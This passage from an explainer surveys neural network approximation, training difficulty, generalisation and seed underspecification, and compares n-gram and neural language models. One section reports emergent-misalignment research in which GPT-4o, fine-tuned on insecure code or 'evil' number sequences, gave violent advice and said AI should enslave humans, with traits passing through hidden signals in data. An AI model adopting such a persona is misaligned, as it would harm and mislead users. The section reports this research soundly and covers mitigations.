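| Fast oscillation, log(sin(100x) + 2) + sin(10x) | 1 | About as accurate as compressed sensing with 700 samples | About as accurate as the networks |
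| Very smooth, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64) | 8 | About 3 correct digits | Nearly 8 correct digits |
| A less smooth ratio of products | 8 | Relative error of about 0.004 | Relative error of about 0.02 |
| A jump from 0 to 1 across a tilted boundary | 2 and 4 | At most 2 correct digits | Does not converge |

Compared with the alternative, the networks did worst on the smooth exponential, even though approximation theory gives excellent guarantees for functions of that kind. A known construction approximates the jump with five nonzero weights, but for an error of 0.001 one of them has to be about a million. Adcock and Dexter started training from weights close to zero, because larger starting weights often made training fail, and they reduced the step size as training went on. The weights never grew large enough to reach such a solution.

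Low training loss did not guarantee a good approximation. A network with 20 layers of 200 units reached the loss Adcock and Dexter were aiming for, but its output had a spike near x = 0.2334 that the target function did not have. With 800 units per layer, the output had several such spikes.

Adcock and Dexter also proved that, for very smooth targets, some network design and training procedure performs as well as compressed sensing. So in these cases the samples contained enough information, and standard training failed to use it. But their procedure makes the network imitate polynomials, so it would do as badly as compressed sensing on the jump. They tested only plain ReLU networks with one standard loss and expected some other designs to do better.

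### Good networks that no algorithm computes

In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some problems accurate and stable networks exist but no algorithm can compute them. A network is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. Their result is stronger than NP-hardness, since even an algorithm with unlimited time fails. Whether a network can be computed also depends on the accuracy required. In some cases, no algorithm can reliably get K digits right, an algorithm can get K − 1 digits right but needs an unlimited amount of training data, and getting K − 2 digits right is easy.

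*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* explains that Colbrook and colleagues also found conditions under which an algorithm does compute an accurate and stable network. One problem that meets these conditions is reconstructing an image from a limited set of its frequencies, as medical scanners do.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) similarly shows that, for many simple classification problems, training a ReLU network of fixed design produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

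### Why training often works anyway

In practice, large networks usually reach a low training loss. Adcock and Dexter trained networks with ten layers of 100 units on 750 samples of a one-input function. With Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, all 20 attempts reached the target loss in under 14,000 passes through the data. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not reach it in 50,000 passes.

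The example at the start of this section suggests why size helps. With one ReLU unit and a starting weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, training gets stuck half the time. If the network adds up ten such units, it gets stuck only when all ten start with negative weights, which happens once in 1,024 times on average.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019) proved in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that stochastic gradient descent finds weights with almost no training error, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, if the network is wide enough and no two training inputs are too similar. In such a wide network, tiny changes to many weights are enough to fit the examples. For changes this small, the loss behaves much like that of a linear model, which has no poor local minima.

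This does not contradict the NP-hardness results, because the network is far larger than the smallest one that would fit. The theorem applies only when the network has many more parameters than training examples. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter, so the theorem does not explain why its training worked. Sutherland also leaves open whether gradient descent generally comes close to the lowest possible training loss.

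For language models, the best evidence is that the loss falls predictably. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and used their results to choose the size of Chinchilla. It did better than Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same amount of computing. But progress is slow. According to the formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited data and training takes about 12 times as many tokens.

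### A bound for next-token prediction

A newer theorem deals with text directly. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that each document has a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes "beer" more likely after "ordered a". The probability that the next token is w is proportional to

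exp( g(last r₁ tokens)·φ₁(w) + h(last r₂ tokens)·φ₂(w) )

The function g covers short-range patterns of the language and is the same for all documents, while h represents the hidden context and differs between documents. The embeddings φ₁ and φ₂ turn each token into lists of m₁ and m₂ numbers, respectively. Kong and colleagues assume that g and h are smooth, so similar contexts lead to similar predictions, and that the φ₂ embeddings are spread almost evenly over a sphere.

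Let W be the size of the vocabulary, n the number of training documents and T their length. For a large enough transformer of suitable shape, the expected reducible loss is then at most of the order of

W/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + m₁r₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + (m₂ − 1)r₂)) + W^(−2β₂/(m₂ − 1))

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here β₁ and β₂ measure the smoothness of g and h. The first term is the cost of learning the embeddings, and the second is the cost of learning g. The third is the cost of working out h from the document itself, which gets easier as the document gets longer. In the proof, attention does this by averaging over what followed similar passages earlier in the document. The last term arises because the vocabulary is finite, and is usually small.

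The bound is a large improvement on counting. Without assumptions about structure, estimating h by counting sequences of r tokens has an error of at least about W^r/T. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and r = 2, a small error therefore requires documents of well over 2.5 billion tokens. But the new rates can still be very slow. If β₁ = 1, m₁ = 10 and r₁ = 3, halving the bound's second term takes 65,536 times as many documents. Kong and colleagues expect better rates if g has further structure, such as being a composition of functions of a few variables each.

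Kong and colleagues do not present their model as a realistic generator of text. In real text, almost all tokens have a negligible probability in any context, but the limits on g and h prevent such extreme differences. The theorem also assumes that the transformer is trained to predict only the last token of each document. Most importantly, it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. Kong and colleagues note that one could add a term for optimisation error, but the theorem gives no way to calculate its size.

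### What counts as inadequate learning

In 1989, Hornik and colleagues named inadequate learning as one of only three possible causes of failure. The phrase suggests that better training was possible. This is true of the smooth exponential, where standard training lost about five digits of accuracy that another procedure could have recovered from similar samples. But no procedure can find the spike in an empty cell without more samples. For a training set built from a set-splitting problem, more samples would not help, but a larger network might. In the cases of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, no training method reaches the required accuracy.

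With a language model, even the first two causes are hard to tell apart. The combined term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not show whether the model needs more text or a better training method.

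## How the learned function behaves away from its training data

A network that fits every training example exactly can still give any output on a new input, so knowing that a function comes from a universal family and fits the data does not tell us its value elsewhere. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White showed that a network with n + 1 hidden units can match the outputs of n training examples and also give any value we choose at one new input.

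Three points on the curve x² are enough to show this. The network

f(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) + c ReLU(x − 1)

gives the correct values 0, 0.25 and 1 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, whatever the weight c is, because the third unit is zero at all three inputs. At x = 2 the output is 2.5 + c. The correct answer, 4, requires c = 1.5, but c = −2.5 gives 0 and c = 97.5 gives 100, and the training loss is zero each time. Inputs between the training points have the same problem, since three more units can add a spike that is zero everywhere except between 0.6 and 0.8.

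More examples from the same range do not help outside it. The earlier network of 50 ReLU units is accurate from 0 to 1, but at x = 10 it gives 18.82, and the correct value is 100. One extra unit with threshold 1 and output weight 9.02 would correct the output at x = 10 without changing anything between 0 and 1. The output at x = 5 would then be 45, but the correct value is 25.

Long contexts rarely repeat, so nearly every text a chatbot continues is a new input in this sense. Language models still continue most of them sensibly. Universality cannot explain this, so the explanation must be in how training picks one function out of all those that fit the training data.

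### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation is that networks are less flexible in practice than in theory. If training could not make a network fit arbitrary data, a good fit would be evidence of a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this on image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can fit such labels only by memorising them.

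| Network | Training labels | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 1.6 million parameters | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception, 1.6 million parameters | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, with the same settings. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, this requires just over 100,000 parameters, far fewer than either network in the table has.

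Regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages overly complicated fits, does not explain the good results either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that the learning algorithm generalises well even though the class of models it can return is not simple.

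### What gradient descent selects

The simplest case is a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example with inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example. Gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2), because the gradient is always a multiple of the example's inputs. If it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), the smallest pair of weights that fits. If it starts at (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first gives 1 and the second gives 3.4. The training example doesn't determine the output for this new input, so the output depends on the training method and the starting weights.

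The architecture of a ReLU network also strongly and predictably affects its outputs away from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained feedforward networks on various curved functions and examined their outputs outside the training range. Along any line leading away from the origin, the outputs became almost straight very close to the edge of the data. A straight line fitted to them had an R² above 0.99 in every case, where 1 is a perfect fit. The outputs of every finite ReLU network eventually become straight along such a line, but in principle this could happen very far from the data. Xu and colleagues proved that it happens quickly for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent in tiny steps, and found the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various sizes.

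The trained networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They did extrapolate linear targets if the training inputs covered all directions from the origin. The errors were much larger when some input coordinates were always positive in training. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of animal and background are missing.

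How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated quadratic targets well, but one with more layers did not, because it computes polynomials of higher degree. The architecture can also be matched to a specific problem. The shortest paths on a road map can be found by repeatedly adding road lengths to known distances and taking the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks could handle larger road maps than those in training. But choosing the right architecture requires knowing the form of the target, which nobody knows for text.

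### A preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) propose a more general answer in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, that networks are strongly biased towards simple functions. They studied a problem small enough to count every function. The input is a list of seven 0s and 1s, so there are 128 possible inputs, and the target function assigns 0 or 1 to each. Training on 64 of them leaves 2^64 functions, about 18 billion billion, that fit the examples and differ only on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing on those inputs.

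Mingard and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by the compressed length of its list of 128 outputs, so K is low for a function that always outputs 1 and high for one whose outputs have no pattern. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K). Because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all possible functions is almost certain to be complex.

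The strength of this bias matters. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. Networks with the stronger and weaker bias both learned the 64 training examples perfectly, but those with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other inputs when the target was simple. The wider range also gave worse results on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the experiment changed the bias and kept the examples the same.

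Gradient descent has a smaller role in this account than in the two-weight example. The functions it found were distributed much like those from randomly drawn weights that happened to fit the training data. But Mingard and colleagues think further biases from the training method probably account for much of the recent progress in language models such as GPT-4.

The bias helps only with simple targets. On very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly, and averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats guessing on unseen inputs. The test inputs were the rest of the same 128, so the experiment does not show what happens when inputs are of a different kind from those in training. On such inputs, a simple rule may be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features of the training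 data. For the camel photographs, "sand means camel" is a simpler rule than any description of a camel, and it fits just as well when every camel is on sand, but it fails when a camel is on grass.

### Same test score, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether the data, architecture and training method together determine the learned function. If so, repeating the training would always give the same behaviour. They fine-tuned BERT (trained the finished model further) 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

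On new sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two models agreed on 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs designed to expose a model that only compares words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

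Some results varied little. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, with accuracies between 0 and 4 per cent, and nearly all did well where comparing words gives the right answer. The training data and the pretrained model thus determined much of the behaviour, including some consistent mistakes, and the seed determined the rest. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that are about equally easy to reach. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the models that used syntax and the models that compared words lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

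D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early counts, however precise, cannot distinguish β = 0.2 with D = 10 from β = 0.6 with D = 2, because both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. By the standard equations, infections peak at about 15 per cent of the population in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second.

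D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, each with a different random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A much larger classifier, fine-tuned 30 times, varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which runs would be most accurate on the altered ones.

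D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 fine-tuned models correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women, and compared this with employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

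Such variation is different from a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helps predict the diagnosis in those pictures whichever model is trained on them, so retraining with another seed would not be expected to help. In an underspecified case, some runs behave well and others badly, but their scores on the usual test do not show which are which.

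Some differences in test scores between runs arise only because the test set is a finite sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the full distribution that the test set samples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models. The spread from 0 to 66 per cent in McCoy and colleagues' experiment is much too large to be explained by test-set sampling.

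Newer work suggests that larger language models trained with different random seeds make more similar predictions, at least on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token distributions of models that differed only in their seed. Early in training the distributions became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models reached agreement faster in the last phase, and the smallest never did. Predictions agreed more for frequent words and for function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. We would expect this if agreement depends on how many examples constrain each prediction.

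In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three models with different seeds chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 3,264 conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.061. The largest gaps tended to be on constructions that the models had learned less well. But on tasks that require going beyond the training examples, the seed can determine whether a model succeeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models tested on longer additions than they had seen in training. The runs fell into a successful group and a failing group, so the average accuracy did not represent either group.

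### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

A model already has behaviour on every topic before fine-tuning, and the new examples usually cover only one. They don't specify whether its behaviour on other topics should change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security hole and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its answers also changed on subjects absent from the examples. In response to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers sometimes included violent advice or claims that AI should enslave humans.

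Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave such answers 20 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. The more capable GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models hardly ever did. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm after a similar check had removed incoherent ones. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it was only 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

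Three controls help to identify the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
- When the user asked for the insecure code, for instance for a lesson on security, training on the same code did not have the effect.

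The last control is the most informative because its code is identical to the original. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intention is what matters. The 6,000 original examples are consistent both with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged and with a generally malicious assistant. Training moved the model some way towards the second.

Betley and colleagues got a similar result without code, by training on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but many of the sequences contained numbers such as 666. The effect was strongest when the questions had the same format as the training examples, and the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. The change is therefore broad, but greatest on inputs that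 resemble the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the number sequences came from a model already misaligned by insecure code, and a filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, although nothing in them looks harmful to a reader.

Others have found the effect in many openly available models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data.

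The broad change in emergent misalignment seems to depend more on the model before fine-tuning, whereas the outcome with the 100 BERTs depended on the seed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data as well while staying better aligned. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

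*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. These directions exist before fine-tuning and seem to represent what kind of character is speaking. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced a rate of up to 45.4 per cent. One explanation is that the model treats insecure code as evidence about its author and adjusts a general representation of that author, which then affects its answers on every topic. Another is that the weight changes that help with insecure code happen to affect other behaviour too. Removing the same directions from the weight updates barely changed the rate (26.6 per cent), which seems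 to count against the second explanation.

Extra constraints can steer training towards other networks in the same family that keep the change narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that avoids the broad effect by adding a KL-divergence penalty, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another. More varied examples also help. Betley and colleagues describe experiments by Wang and colleagues that mixed harmless examples with insecure code. The broad effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure.

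## Word counts and neural networks compared as next-word estimates

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its answers on subjects that the examples never mentioned. This could not happen to an n-gram model, because adding the same code to its corpus would raise only the counts of the word sequences in that code.

### A probability worked out by hand

A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose its corpus has 10,000 words and a vocabulary of 1,000, and we want the probabilities of "sat" and "slept" after "the cat". With invented counts, there are four ways to estimate them:

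| Context used | Occurrences | "sat" | "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | 20 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 0/20 = 0 |
| "cat" | 50 | 15/50 = 0.3 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| None, only the word's frequency | 10,000 | 40/10,000 = 0.004 | 10/10,000 = 0.001 |
| None, all words equally likely | – | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |

The top row alone makes "slept" impossible, so the model's loss would be infinite on any text containing "the cat slept". Smoothing solves this by giving some probability to sequences that the corpus lacks. One method, interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four rows. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01,

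P(slept | the cat) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0121

The same weights give 0.330 for "sat".

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) used interpolation as one of their baselines in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. They fitted the weights on separate text and used different weights for rare and common contexts, because the trigram estimate is more reliable when the context is common. Another method, backoff, uses a shorter context only when the longer one has too few examples. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which did better than plain backoff in their tests, also takes into account how many different words a word follows. "Francisco" may be common in a corpus, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after an unfamiliar context.

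Almost all of the 0.0121 comes from the two places where the corpus has "cat slept", and anyone can look them up. If one is a misprint for "cat leapt", correcting it lowers the count from 2 to 1, and we can work out by hand that the probability falls to about 0.0061. If von Davier had used a trigram model for his exam questions, he could have searched his articles for the word sequences that led the model to describe a pregnancy in a male patient.

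*N-gram Language Models*, a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses a corpus of 9,332 sentences from people asking a computer about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "want" occurs 927 times, followed six times by "Chinese" and once by "English". A bigram model, which uses one word of context, gives "I want Chinese food" a probability of 0.00019 and "I want English food" 0.000031. The second probability depends heavily on the one sentence in which "English" follows "want".

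### What the counts leave out

"The cat slept" has a reasonable probability only because "cat slept" occurs elsewhere in the corpus. As in a full table, this doesn't make "the dog slept" more likely. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely.

Class-based n-gram models partly fix this by sorting words into groups and counting sequences of groups. If "cat" and "dog" are in the same group, they share evidence. But a model with a few hundred groups has to treat many different words as alike.

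A trigram model also ignores everything before the last two words. Jurafsky and Martin show a sentence, drawn at random from a trigram model of Jane Austen's novels, that includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Each short stretch sounds like Austen, but the whole makes no sense. Counting whole sentences would not help, because most sentences never repeat.

### Word vectors

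The model of Bengio and colleagues gives each word a vector, a list of between 30 and 100 numbers. It joins the vectors of the last few words into one long list x and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

H, U and W are tables of weights, b and d are biases, and tanh is the activation function. The term Wx connects the word vectors directly to the scores, and some versions leave it out. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the word vectors along with all the other weights.

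The small network in the first section shows how a neural network shares evidence between similar words. It represented "the" by 1 and "cat" by 2, and gave "sat" a probability of 0.665 after "the cat". If training has given "dog" the nearby value 2.1, the same weights give "sat" a probability of 0.679 after "the dog", even if that phrase never occurred in the corpus. Training on more examples of "the cat sat" usually also raises the probability of "the dog sat". Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, because this lowers the loss.

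Bengio and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that always divides its probability equally among 100 words, including the right one, has a perplexity of 100. The researchers trained the models separately on 800,000 words from the Brown corpus and 14 million words of Associated Press news.

| Model | Perplexity, Brown | Perplexity, Associated Press |
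|---|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser-Ney, four words of context | 321 | 117 |
| Class-based, 500 groups | 312 | – |
| Neural network alone | 276 | – |
| Neural network averaged with the trigram | 252 | 109 |

In "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", the best count model had a perplexity 24 per cent higher than the best combination of a neural network and an interpolated trigram on Brown, but only about 7 per cent higher on the news text. The gain is not all due to the network, since both combinations gave the trigram half the weight. On Brown, the network alone still beat every count model, but the paper gives no such result for the news text. The paper concludes from the success of averaging that the two kinds of model make mistakes in different places.

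The network also benefited more than Kneser-Ney from longer contexts on the Brown corpus. Going from two words of context to four lowered the network's perplexity from 293 to 279 in one configuration, while Kneser-Ney improved only from 323 to 321. But on the larger news corpus, Kneser-Ney improved from 127 to 117, so longer contexts help count-based models when there is enough text. Training the network on the news corpus took about three weeks on 40 processors.

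Transformers extended both advantages. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, compared with five words for Bengio's largest network. Larger versions also predict better. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, perplexity fell from 22.86 for the smallest GPT-2 to 14.61 for the largest. For Llama-2, a family of models from 2023, it fell from 5.83 with 7 billion parameters to 4.65 with 70 billion. The two families divide text into different tokens, so these figures are comparable only within a family, and not with Bengio's.

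Sharing evidence between contexts helps only when similar contexts have similar continuations. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers on artificial n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, where the probabilities after one context are no guide to those after another. A transformer can represent any n-gram model, but the transformers tested did worse on these than count-based methods.

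### How readable the tables were

The example with "the cat slept" makes n-gram models look more transparent than the large ones were. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described Google models with up to 300 billion n-grams, taken from as many as 2 trillion tokens. Reading the largest model at one n-gram per second would take about 9,500 years. Large models are also less tidy than a table on paper because of how they save space. Jurafsky and Martin describe standard methods, such as dropping rare sequences, rounding probabilities to between 4 and 8 bits, and replacing each word in memory with a numerical code.

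A computer can still search such a table. It could, for example, list every two-word context after which "pregnancy" has a probability above 0.1. People could also check any single estimate. But a text of 500 words depends on hundreds of entries in succession, and nobody can tell from 300 billion entries what kinds of text the model will write.

### Counting in trillions of tokens

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on context length. Their model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts what follows it there. Storing all the counts in advance would be impossible, since a table of five-token sequences from 1.4 trillion tokens already takes 28 terabytes. Instead, they sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the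 computer can count them by finding the first and the last. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens.

They tested the model with counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The model was right for 47 per cent of tokens in human writing, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to four tokens of context. When at least the last 15 tokens matched the corpus, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time. Such long matches are unusual, though. For about half of the tokens, even a corpus this large contained no match longer than six tokens.

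The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. Counting also helped a much better network: mixing in counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama-2 from 4.65 to 3.95. However, Liu, Min and colleagues found that the mixture could harm open-ended writing, because the counts sometimes give a high probability to a completely irrelevant token and the text then goes off topic.

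### How much of a transformer the counts describe

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often a simple rule based on counts gives the same prediction as a transformer. Each rule looks at up to the last seven tokens and keeps each one, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the next token from counts of what followed matching sequences in the training data. After "Roxy loved to" in one children's story, the transformer's top prediction was "play". A rule matching a full stop, any token, and then "loved to" gives the same prediction.

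For each prediction, Nguyen picked whichever of 378 such rules came closest to the transformer's output. The chosen rule's top prediction matched the transformer's for 79 per cent of tokens in simple children's stories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia articles.

These figures overstate how predictable the transformer is, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's output. A single fixed rule, backoff with up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer only 57 and 44 per cent of the time. Nguyen calls his result a description rather than an explanation because it doesn't determine in advance which rule will fit. A rule and the transformer can also make the same top prediction but assign different probabilities. The average distance between the transformer's distribution and that of the closest rule was 0.27 for the children's stories, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

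He also trained five models on the same stories in different orders. A rule tended to fit well when the five models gave similar predictions for a context, even if that context was rare in the training data, and less well when their predictions varied.

The word counts that a neural network's estimates match most closely change during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved stages of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probability a model gives a word mostly follows the word's overall frequency. Later it is closest to bigram estimates, then trigram estimates, and so on up to five-word sequences. The order was the same for transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

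They then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. The sum explained up to 98 per cent of the variance early in training and, after the first few steps, at least half of it in every model. The fit fell most in the largest models, during the same period in which they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues therefore suggest that the largest models' predictions reflect more complex cues by then.

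The agreement between word counts and the transformer rules out the idea that the transformer's function is unlike anything we can describe. It doesn't show that the transformer works by looking up counts, because any two good predictors will agree on what follows "the United States of", however they work.

The unmatched predictions matter more than their share of the total suggests. If the best rule agrees with the transformer on 79 per cent of tokens, and we treat each token as independent, the two agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. One different word can change the meaning of an answer, and it changes the context for every word after it. The results for the largest models also suggest that counts don't describe some of their most useful abilities. The unmatched predictions may still follow rules of another kind. Nguyen speculates that models apply rules to categories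 of words instead of particular tokens, but a short and correct list of such rules would be difficult to find.

### Matching an output to training text

Every estimate in a count model can be traced to particular sentences in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that looks for similar links between a neural network's answers and its training data. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The training data for one of these models contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

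OLMoTrace uses the infini-gram index to find the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. In one case, a model correctly solved a competition problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation in the data from the last stage of training. That line gives the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 as 210.

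Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model might have written the same line without any one of them, because it had seen the formula in thousands of others. This is especially clear when a passage occurs more than ten times, because the tool then shows a random ten of the documents that contain it.

The true source may also share no long passage with the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each changed name breaks the match into short pieces, which many other programs also contain.

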